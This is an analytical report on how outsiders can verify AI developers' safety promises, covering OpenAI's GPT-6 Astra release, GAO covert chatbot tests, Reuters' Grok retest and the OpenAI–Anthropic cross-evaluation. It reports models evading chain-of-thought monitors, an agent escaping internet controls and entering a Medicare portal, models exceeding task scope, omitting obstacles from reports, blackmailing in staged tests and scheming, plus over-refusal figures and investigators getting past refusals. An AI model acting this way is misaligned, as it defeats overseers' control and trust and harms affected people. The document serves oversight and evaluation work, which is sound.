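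The release began two days later. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, and OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ordinary version would do defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. So OpenAI planned to restrict access for only a matter of days, and the restriction on what Astra would do would last longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated the day of the launch, already calls Astra the most capable model the company has "ever broadly deployed".

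### Which promises outsiders could check

| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What outsiders could see at the release |
|---|---|
| It will publish test results, its reasons for release and its safeguards | A long safety report, published on launch day |
| It will use outside evaluators "when available and feasible" | The names of at least three outside evaluators in that report |
| It expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Apparently no new version |
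| It will halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | OpenAI's own account of what it paused and restarted |
| It will protect Critical models adequately during development | OpenAI's own account of its internal controls |
| It will release such a model only with sufficient safeguards | What the model refuses, but little of how OpenAI judged this sufficient |

OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on time, and parts of it were unflattering. The report discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons. Astra was better at controlling that text, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has also corrected the report in public, for example after finding that it had misconfigured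 a health test. Outside evaluators provide a partial check on its results. OpenAI lists evaluations of Astra's alignment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. OpenAI also tested how well the model resists attacks, working with Gray Swan, which develops tools for such tests.

The promise to halt is much harder to assess. OpenAI stopped work that fell short of its new requirements but continued some training of Astra that met them. It can argue that this complied, because the framework requires a halt only until a standard exists. But its August announcements only outline the requirements, without enough detail for an outsider to check the company's systems against them. A company that simply declared its existing controls to be the Critical standard could have published a similar account, though an evaluator embedded in the company could have told the difference.

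OpenAI wrote only that it expected to make the update, so its absence isn't a breach. But it means the company reached its most dangerous level of cyber capability before finishing the public rules for that level.

### What a limited release tests

A developer can use a limited release to test its safeguards and monitoring on real users, and to practise handling incidents, while few people are exposed to any failure. OpenAI's framework lists gradual release to wider groups both as a safeguard and, with careful monitoring for abuse, as a way to measure whether safeguards work.

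Users can most easily check how often the safeguards stop harmless work. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the API would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers notice such failures immediately and have good reason to complain, whereas someone who gets dangerous help from a model is unlikely to report it.

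OpenAI distinguishes two ways Astra could cause serious harm: a malicious user could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. A limited release is a poor test of the safeguards against misuse because the developer has chosen users who are unlikely to attempt it. Suppose one public user in 10,000 would seriously try to misuse the model, and vetting reduces this to one in a million. A million public users would include about a hundred such people, but the chance of finding one among 1,000 vetted users is about 0.1%. A month without misuse would then be almost certain even if the safeguards didn't work. The users also know that OpenAI is monitoring them and can withdraw their access, so anyone tempted to misuse the model has a reason to wait.

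In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round a model's refusals on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers then screen the conversation and may catch most of the roughly one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse, but an attacker can keep trying. Vetted defenders doing their jobs will rarely try this hard to get past the safeguards.

A limited release is more useful for finding out whether the model oversteps on its own, since that doesn't require a malicious user. If Astra exceeded its instructions in one long task out of 10,000, and 1,000 vetted users each gave it a hundred such tasks, it would overstep about ten times, but someone would still have to notice. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra has tools, but Astra evaded monitors in some tests, so an empty log is less reassuring. OpenAI replies that Astra mostly evaded monitors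 when told to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also had encouraging results from before the release. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test in which a model was given very hard tasks and could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only in situations like those tested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to consider the signs that Astra could recognise tests.

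### Starting small

Economists have studied when small tests can build trust. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Joel Watson modelled partners who are unsure whether the other will betray them and who can raise the stakes over time. If they start small, an early betrayal does little damage, so two trustworthy partners can begin to cooperate despite serious doubts about each other. An untrustworthy partner who expects a large increase in the stakes soon will wait for it. If the stakes grow slowly, the wait is longer, and an impatient partner is more likely to betray early.

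A simple example shows what small tests miss. Suppose that a party gains s by breaking a promise, where s is the size of the stake. Others detect the breach with a probability of 0.5, and the party then loses a future relationship worth 10. Breaking the promise pays only if

s > 0.5 × 10 = 5

A party that doesn't care about its promise will still keep it at a stake of 4, because breaking it would gain 4 but lose 5 on average. Trustworthy and untrustworthy parties both pass every test with a stake below 5, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The observer can tell them apart only at stakes above 5, where a breach does more damage.

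Closer monitoring can make the trial a worse guide to later conduct. If the chance of detection during a trial is 0.9, breaking the promise is worthwhile only when the stake exceeds 9. If that chance falls to 0.2 after the general release, the threshold drops to 2. An untrustworthy party facing a stake of 4 would then keep its promise throughout the trial and break it afterwards.

Small tests can expose parties that don't value the future much. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a party is trustworthy, and that half of all untrustworthy parties are impatient and value the relationship at 4 instead of 10. The impatient parties break their promises whenever the stake exceeds 2, so they all do so in a test with a stake of 3, and the observer catches half of them. A clean result raises the observer's confidence to 76%. Repeating the test can never raise it above about 82%, because the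 more patient untrustworthy parties always pass.

OpenAI probably belongs with the patient parties, whatever its intentions. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company with that much to lose has good reason to behave well during a small, closely watched release. An observer learns more when keeping a promise would put the company at a disadvantage, for example when a rival is about to overtake it.

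### Costly signals and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A costly signal is an act that requires a party to give something up, and that it would be unlikely to perform unless its stated intention were real. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), used the idea to explain how states that fear each other can reassure each other. The sacrifice must be small enough for a trustworthy state to accept for the sake of cooperation, but too large for a state that plans to exploit the other side. If being trusted is worth 10 to a trustworthy party and 6 to an untrustworthy one, only the trustworthy party would sacrifice 8 for it. Both would sacrifice 3, so a signal that small would not distinguish them.

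Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguish four types of costly signal by how the sender bears the cost. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 includes a rough example of each.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example from OpenAI in 2026 |
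|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Publishing a time limit for responding to security alerts |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Losing two weeks of training |
| Instalment costs | Continually, for as long as it keeps its word | Monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later actions can offset some of the cost | Withholding a model and selling an improved version later |

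A signal also has to be visible. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders can't see a training run stop and have no independent figure for the cost. Customers wouldn't have noticed if the company had exaggerated its pause.

OpenAI's decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned next version of Astra, was easier to see. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done. The company did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, but customers had to wait about seven weeks, until 17 November, for a new Astra.

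Withholding the model put the company at a disadvantage in competing with Anthropic for business customers. How much this should reassure an observer depends on how often a less committed company would have done the same. Such a company would also have had reasons to withhold it, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face one would have been very damaging. Suppose that a committed developer would withhold such a model 75% of the time and an uncommitted one 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which raises an observer's confidence in the developer from 70% to 85%. That is a larger change than most clean trials could justify, although the 75% and 30% figures are guesses.

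OpenAI based the decision on internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released to the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how badly the model behaved, or whether OpenAI would also withhold a model that was dangerous but pleased its customers. It is also unclear how much OpenAI lost by withholding the model, since it may have reused much of the work in the next version.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes the decision harder to interpret. When reporting on their work, it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). They were also easier to talk out of their rules in early tests. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some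 tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

One reason OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model reported its work poorly to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may report its work far better than GPT-6.1 Astra but still worse than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would need to see the withheld model's results to find out whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted a lower standard.

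Both GPT-6.2 models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI tightened their default limits so much that it admits the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Customers can check this by giving both generations the same task.

### How soon outsiders hear about incidents

A clean record is only as reliable as the reporting of incidents. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gives employees a way to raise possible violations and promises to investigate them. The framework includes no promise to tell the people whose systems an incident affects.

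In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten and possibly up to forty days later. In the meantime it published its case for releasing Astra and began the release. OpenAI was able to disclose quickly, since on 7 August it had publicly reported Astra's possible cyber capabilities within a day of reaching its conclusion about them. It may, however, have needed time to establish what the agent had done in the Medicare portal.

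The Medicare incident happened before Astra's release, so it is not evidence that the release went badly, but it shows how long outsiders might have to wait for bad news. At least 72 days passed between the event and the notification. If something similar had happened on the day Astra launched, and OpenAI had taken as long to report it, the government concerned would have heard in mid-November at the earliest. The lack of bad news in September was therefore only weak evidence that the release had gone well.

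OpenAI later gave a more detailed account of another incident, in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September despite controls meant to keep it off the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the work after two and a half hours, then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

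Outsiders can compare those times with a rule OpenAI had published in August. Under this rule, if monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the rule covered this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI supplied both the rule and the times, which is modest evidence of its candour, even though the result is unflattering.

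In November OpenAI described further changes, including a new central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also said it investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not anyone is harmed, and discloses it externally where possible and appropriate. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The words "possible and appropriate" leave the timing to OpenAI. If the company had promised to notify the owner of an affected system within a fixed number of days of learning about an incident, Australia could have checked whether it did so.

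## Covert tests of public chatbots by the GAO and Reuters

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot for failures without waiting for the developer to report them. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots gave them information that could help someone plan an attack. A few months earlier, Reuters had tested Grok soon after its owner announced limits on sexualised images of real people, and found that it still made them. The GAO showed that the safeguards of all four chatbots could fail, but this is weak evidence that any of the companies broke a written promise. Reuters' simpler test supports a stronger conclusion, because Grok's owner had just said what the chatbot would stop doing.

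### How the GAO ran its tests

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked the GAO how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. The GAO studied the question from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The report, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October, and the GAO released it on 18 November.

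MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used American chatbots, then randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios. One scenario was a mass-casualty attack, and the other was an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the GAO tested each chatbot once without the developers' knowledge, so the developers could not prepare.

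Every chatbot refused some requests at first. The investigators got past the safeguards each time and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, according to the GAO's summary, *Artificial Intelligence*. The GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The investigators then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they judged the resulting plans "largely viable" despite some errors, although they changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a less demanding test than whether the attack would succeed. The plans were also partly the investigators' work, since they combined the chatbots' responses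 with outside sources and the investigators' own experience.

The GAO has not disclosed its prompts, its methods for getting past the safeguards, or which chatbot produced which results. Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of IT and cybersecurity, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that there was "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research. Withholding these details makes the tests harder for an attacker to copy, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating them, so readers have to rely on the GAO's account.

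### What four failures in four tests establish

Let p be the rate at which a chatbot's safeguards would fail in a test like the GAO's. The chance of four failures in four independent tests is p⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

If the true failure rate were below 47%, four failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 47% is a one-sided 95% lower bound. By the same reasoning, four trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 53%.

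The bound holds only if the platforms and scenarios were random samples of the ones it is supposed to describe, but the GAO picked the platforms for their popularity and chose the two scenarios itself. Assigning the scenarios at random kept the investigators from giving each chatbot the task they expected it to fail, but it didn't make the two tasks typical of what attackers want. Each chatbot was tested once and failed, so the same formula gives a lower bound of just 5% for any single chatbot.

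The design also could not have shown whether one scenario was harder to guard against than the other. Suppose two of the four chatbots had weak safeguards and would fail either scenario, while the other two would pass either one. Two of the six ways to assign two chatbots to each scenario put both weak chatbots on the same one. One scenario would therefore have looked much harder to guard against a third of the time, just by luck.

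Anthropic made the same general criticism, saying that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing platforms. The GAO agreed. In another covert test, published on 16 October, its investigators sent the US military 26 requests for personnel records. The GAO also cautioned that this test was "nongeneralizable" (Glenn, 2026, *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members’ records from the Pentagon*).

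However, the GAO's main finding doesn't depend on a failure rate. The GAO set out to describe four chatbots, tested all four and got usable information from each. A single verified success shows that a safeguard can fail, and may be enough for someone planning an attack.

The results look very different when counted by request instead of by test. Walsh said the GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. By the company's count, a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to suggestions of something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but added that the GAO had still got the information it was after.

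OpenAI's reply allows a rough calculation. The company reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies, a failure rate of 0.9%. If every request had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in 325 requests would be

1 − (1 − 3/325)^325 = 95%

The probability would reach 50% after 75 requests. Almost every patient tester can therefore eventually get past a safeguard that works on more than 99% of requests. Real requests aren't independent, because testers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances. But one bad response is rarely a complete plan. The count of three is also OpenAI's own, and the GAO may have found more than three of the 325 responses useful.

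### What the companies replied

Anthropic told the GAO that it could not verify the findings, though it did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen the safeguards. The request is reasonable, and the GAO has traditionally met such requests when it tests other bodies. GAO (2007) describes a "corrective action briefing" after each covert operation, at which GAO staff share the results with the organisation they tested and may suggest remedies. Giving a developer the prompts privately would carry much less risk than publishing them.

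Anthropic also objected that the GAO had not measured uplift, which is how much a chatbot helps someone beyond what they could already do, for example with a web search. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Yet it wrote in its summary that the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", while conceding that the information wasn't new. The "weeks or months" figure is an estimate, since the GAO had no comparison group.

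A proper comparison would give two similar groups of people the same task and the same amount of time, with one group using a chatbot and the other using only a search engine. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. If the two groups did equally well, the chatbots would have added little danger, even though their safeguards had failed. Anthropic's objection is therefore about how much harm the failures could do, not whether they happened.

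OpenAI complained that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and the GAO's own analysis. The GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Both may be right, because a tester can build a harmful plan largely from answers that a reviewer would find acceptable individually. The reviewer would then count very few bad responses.

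OpenAI also replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the requests behind the three responses OpenAI had faulted. Nobody outside the company verified this. Even if the report is accurate, the replay was a much easier test than the original because it only repeated old requests, whereas an investigator who is refused writes a new one.

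Chance could also explain part of the improvement. Chatbots often answer the same request differently each time, and OpenAI examined three requests that it had picked because they went wrong. If the old model answered each one badly half the time, it would refuse all three on a second attempt one time in eight. Running each request several times on both models would separate a real improvement from luck.

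Google said that it continues to improve its safeguards and that the GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology since the tests. It also argued that the GAO had used paid American accounts, which it moderates differently because it considers them less risky than free or foreign ones. This would explain a weaker response from Grok, but it is not very reassuring, since an attacker can also pay for a subscription.

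All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Any company would probably say this whether or not its safeguards had become much stronger, so the statements alone are little evidence of improvement.

### Which promises the tests bear on

The GAO showed that chatbot safeguards do not reliably prevent this kind of misuse. Walsh went further, saying that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". But the companies' written commitments do not go as far as guaranteeing prevention, and the tests only loosely match most of those commitments.

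| Statement | What the GAO's tests show |
|---|---|
| Safeguards reliably stop people from getting help with an attack (a common assumption) | False for all four chatbots in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI: models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent | OpenAI concedes that three responses fell short of its policies |
| Google: users must not generate outputs that enable dangerous activities | The investigators broke this rule, which binds users |
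| Anthropic: it assumes that any single protection can fail, so it uses several layers | All the layers together did not keep the information from the investigators |
| Companies test their models before release | Nothing directly, since a tested model can still fail |

OpenAI's statement comes from its Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The statement comes closest to a written standard that the tests could show a company had failed to meet. But a response violates it only if the conversation gave the model reason to suspect the user, and readers can't judge that without the prompts. OpenAI's admission about three responses is therefore better evidence on this point than the GAO's published results.

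The tests are even less relevant to the commitments on extreme risks. A conventional bomb attack falls outside the three fields OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers, so a chatbot could help plan one without OpenAI breaching the framework.

A failure is even weaker evidence against a promise of reasonable efforts when the test is hard to pass. Suppose a company making serious efforts would fail a 12-hour covert test 90% of the time and a careless company would fail 99% of the time. An observer who was 70% confident that a company was making serious efforts would then be 68% confident after seeing it fail. These percentages are guesses, but Anthropic's concession about determined testers suggests that even a serious company would fail often.

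### Suspended accounts and deleted chats

One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. The GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. The agency counts suspensions among the safeguards its prompts triggered, but a suspension can also be a mistake.

In one example shortly after the report came out, OpenAI gave a specific safety reason for a decision it later withdrew. It deactivated the account of Real America's Voice, a conservative television network, for "Election Interference", then restored it and apologised for the mistake, according to RedState's *So It Begins* (2026). RedState, also a conservative outlet, treats the episode as censorship. The network said that its staff used ChatGPT for script research, graphics and coding, and that it received no warning.

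An observer can partly tell the explanations apart. If effective monitoring would suspend 30% of accounts that behaved like the investigators', and random faults suspend one account in 1,000, the suspension is 300 times as probable under effective monitoring as under a random fault, so a fault is a poor explanation. A crude filter is harder to rule out. If it suspended 10% of everyone who discussed bombs at length, including novelists and reporters, the suspension would be only three times as probable under effective monitoring as under the filter. An observer who thought the two equally likely before the suspension would then be 75% confident that the monitoring was effective.

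The deleted chats are even more ambiguous, since software may lose part of a very long conversation for reasons unrelated to its content. A future test could separate these explanations with three groups of accounts. One would ask for help with an attack, another would ask legitimate questions about the same subjects, and the last would hold equally long conversations about something harmless. If the company deleted chats in all three groups, the most likely cause would be a software fault. If it deleted them only in the first two, it probably had a crude filter. Deletions only in the first group would suggest that the company could recognise malicious use.

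The company suspended the account after the investigators had already obtained the information, so the suspension did not prevent the first misuse. It could still have prevented later misuse, and a company that had promised only to monitor its users and act against violators could fairly cite it. Deletion also removes evidence that the chatbot failed, so testers need to save each response as they receive it.

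The GAO anonymised the platforms, so outsiders cannot tell which company to credit for the suspension. An observer with no other information should assign each of the four a 25% chance of being responsible.

### Reuters' retest of Grok

Grok's image generator caused an international scandal in January 2026, when users got it to undress pictures of women and children. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), Grok's developer, xAI, called the problem "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". By 9 January, xAI had limited image generation to paying users. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that this would help, because anyone could buy a month's subscription.

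On 14 January X, Elon Musk's social network, announced further restrictions to stop Grok from undressing images of real people, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, then uploaded photos and asked Grok to alter them, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. Malwarebytes puts the number of prompts in the dozens.

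Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images after reporters said that the people in the photos did not consent, were vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. Unlike the GAO, the reporters did not need hours of effort to get past a refusal in these cases, even though their requests stated why Grok should have declined.

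*Grok still produces sexualized images*, in the fuller text carried by the Irish Examiner, also reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images. Whether X kept its promise depends on what it promised, and accounts of that differ. Kapoor describes restrictions to stop the chatbot from undressing real people, while Reuters describes curbs on Grok's public output. X appears to have largely kept its promise if that promise covered only what Grok posts publicly. But if X promised that Grok would stop making such images of real people, it was breaking that promise within three weeks through the private chatbot.

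X and xAI could have defended themselves with the narrower reading, but they did not address Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly sent a standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Independent. If xAI sends this reply to journalists whatever they ask, it is not evidence about Grok either way. It also gives readers no reason to doubt the images the reporters obtained.

### Why a retest after a promise is stronger evidence

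The 14 January announcement made Reuters' results easier to interpret than the GAO's. It described a particular kind of image, so an observer could recognise a failure. It was also dated, so xAI could not attribute the results to an older version, as Google did in its response to the GAO. xAI could argue that it had promised something else only because of the disagreement about public and private output.

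Retesting after a promised fix also lets outsiders estimate how a non-compliant developer would perform instead of guessing. They can use the chatbot's behaviour before the promise, because a company that changed nothing should get roughly the same results again.

Suppose a chatbot used to comply with 80% of one kind of request, and a working fix would reduce this to 5%. An observer who is 70% confident that the fix works then sees the chatbot comply with one new request of that kind. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06, so the observer's confidence falls to 13%. The same observer lost only two percentage points of confidence in a company's efforts after a failure in the GAO's kind of test.

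The conclusion gets stronger quickly as reporters send more requests. If the chatbot complies with six out of ten, that result is about 33,000 times as probable if nothing has changed as it is if the fix works. But a weak fix that reduced compliance from 80% to 50% would make the result about 2.3 times as probable as no change would. The retest would therefore show that the fix had not worked as promised, but not that the company had done nothing. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, and reporters learn less from each attempt when they try similar wordings on one chatbot.

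If the chatbot refused all five requests in a retest, that would be strong evidence of a fix, at least for requests of that kind, because an unchanged chatbot would do so in only about one in 3,000 retests. The main danger is that the company has blocked only the exact wordings that testers published the first time, so a retest should include new ones.

The GAO could now run such a retest itself. SpaceXAI made the most testable claim in its reply when it said it had configured Grok to refuse requests with criminal intent "even when that intent is hidden". The GAO could test this with the same scenario and 12-hour limit, again without telling the company. It withheld its prompts, which would help because developers can't block wordings they haven't seen. It would need new prompts for ChatGPT, since OpenAI has already replayed the old requests on its newer model.

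## Laboratories testing one another and admitting outside evaluators

Rival AI companies are unusually capable testers of each other's models, though not neutral ones. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The tests showed a lot about how six models behave under pressure, but could not show whether either company kept its promises about security, testing before release or pausing development, because those promises concern what happens inside the company. In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. By the end of November Anthropic had given close to that level of access to six people from the evaluation nonprofit METR, while OpenAI had admitted four organisations on narrower terms.

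### The exchange of tests in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested models that the other was already selling. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July. It came out in August, on the same day that OpenAI (2025) published its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

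Both companies worked through the public API, as any paying developer could. Each relaxed some of the filters outside its models for the other, because these would have blocked many of the test questions. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have extra instructions and filters. The GAO's investigators, by contrast, had to get past every protection an ordinary customer meets.

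Anthropic relied mostly on an automated tester, a version of Claude that played the user and invented unusual situations, such as a job running a city's water supply during a drought. Another copy of Claude then graded the conversations, usually without information about which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. OpenAI tested four areas: whether a model obeys its operator's instructions over a user's, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its rules), how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes, for example by lying about a task it has not done.

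| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
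| Questions of fact without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made up more answers |
| Scheming in 13 staged tasks | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

The results on misuse were the most worrying. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events, usually after just a direct request. Anthropic had given them custom instructions that encouraged this, as developers can also do. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but generally needed a more elaborate pretext. All the models except o3 also showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, models from both companies ended up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional.

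These scores are a poor basis for ranking the models, and neither company wanted readers to use them that way. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using tools in about 6% of conversations. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but researchers who read the answers attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader.

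The choice of prompts can also distort a comparison. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had devised to break particular models, and it cautioned that the test may miss other models' weaknesses. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers keep only the prompts that broke their own model, that model will do very badly on the test, while the rival will still fail on only 10%. The Claude models beat o3 on OpenAI's test, but OpenAI said it expected this because the examples targeted its own models.

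OpenAI ran each scheming task 100 times per model and counted the tasks in which a model never schemed. By the formula for trials with no failures, a model that never schemed in 100 runs of a task could still scheme on that task up to 3% of the time.

A rival has an interest in finding faults, which makes its praise more credible than its criticism. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, and a company trying to embarrass its competitor is unlikely to have published that. However, each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and the two exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. This arrangement discourages unfair criticism, but it might also discourage criticism that is harsh but fair.

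### Why the exchange could not check internal promises

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to test models before release, but the exchange covered only models that were already public. Anthropic did not have access during the testing to GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. The exchange also could not show how well either company's filters worked, since each had relaxed some of them. It revealed nothing about how well the companies guarded their weights, because that cannot be tested just by questioning a model.

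The exchange showed that two competitors could agree to tests and publish unflattering results about each other, but neither risked very much. Any customer could have run many of the same tests through the API, although without the relaxed filters. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 had already improved on the models in the reports, and Anthropic said the same about Claude Opus 4.1.

OpenAI described the exchange as the first major exercise of its kind and hoped it would show how to assess safety across the industry. It added that independent bodies, such as the US and UK government testers, are especially useful for standardising tests. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers are often unfamiliar with the other company's models. They thought publishing the test materials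 for anyone to use would be easier to do on a large scale.

### From reading documents to working in the office

Anthropic took a step towards inside access in October 2025. It published an assessment of the risk that its deployed models would sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their wishes, together with a review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that such behaviour would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". For its review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This was far more than an API tester sees, but Anthropic supplied all of it. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

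On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that they would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how models behave during training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access was to be permanent.

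Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that "independent evaluators with employee-like access is a great idea" and that OpenAI would do the same, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply endorsed Amodei's argument without naming any policy, so outsiders had nothing to check.

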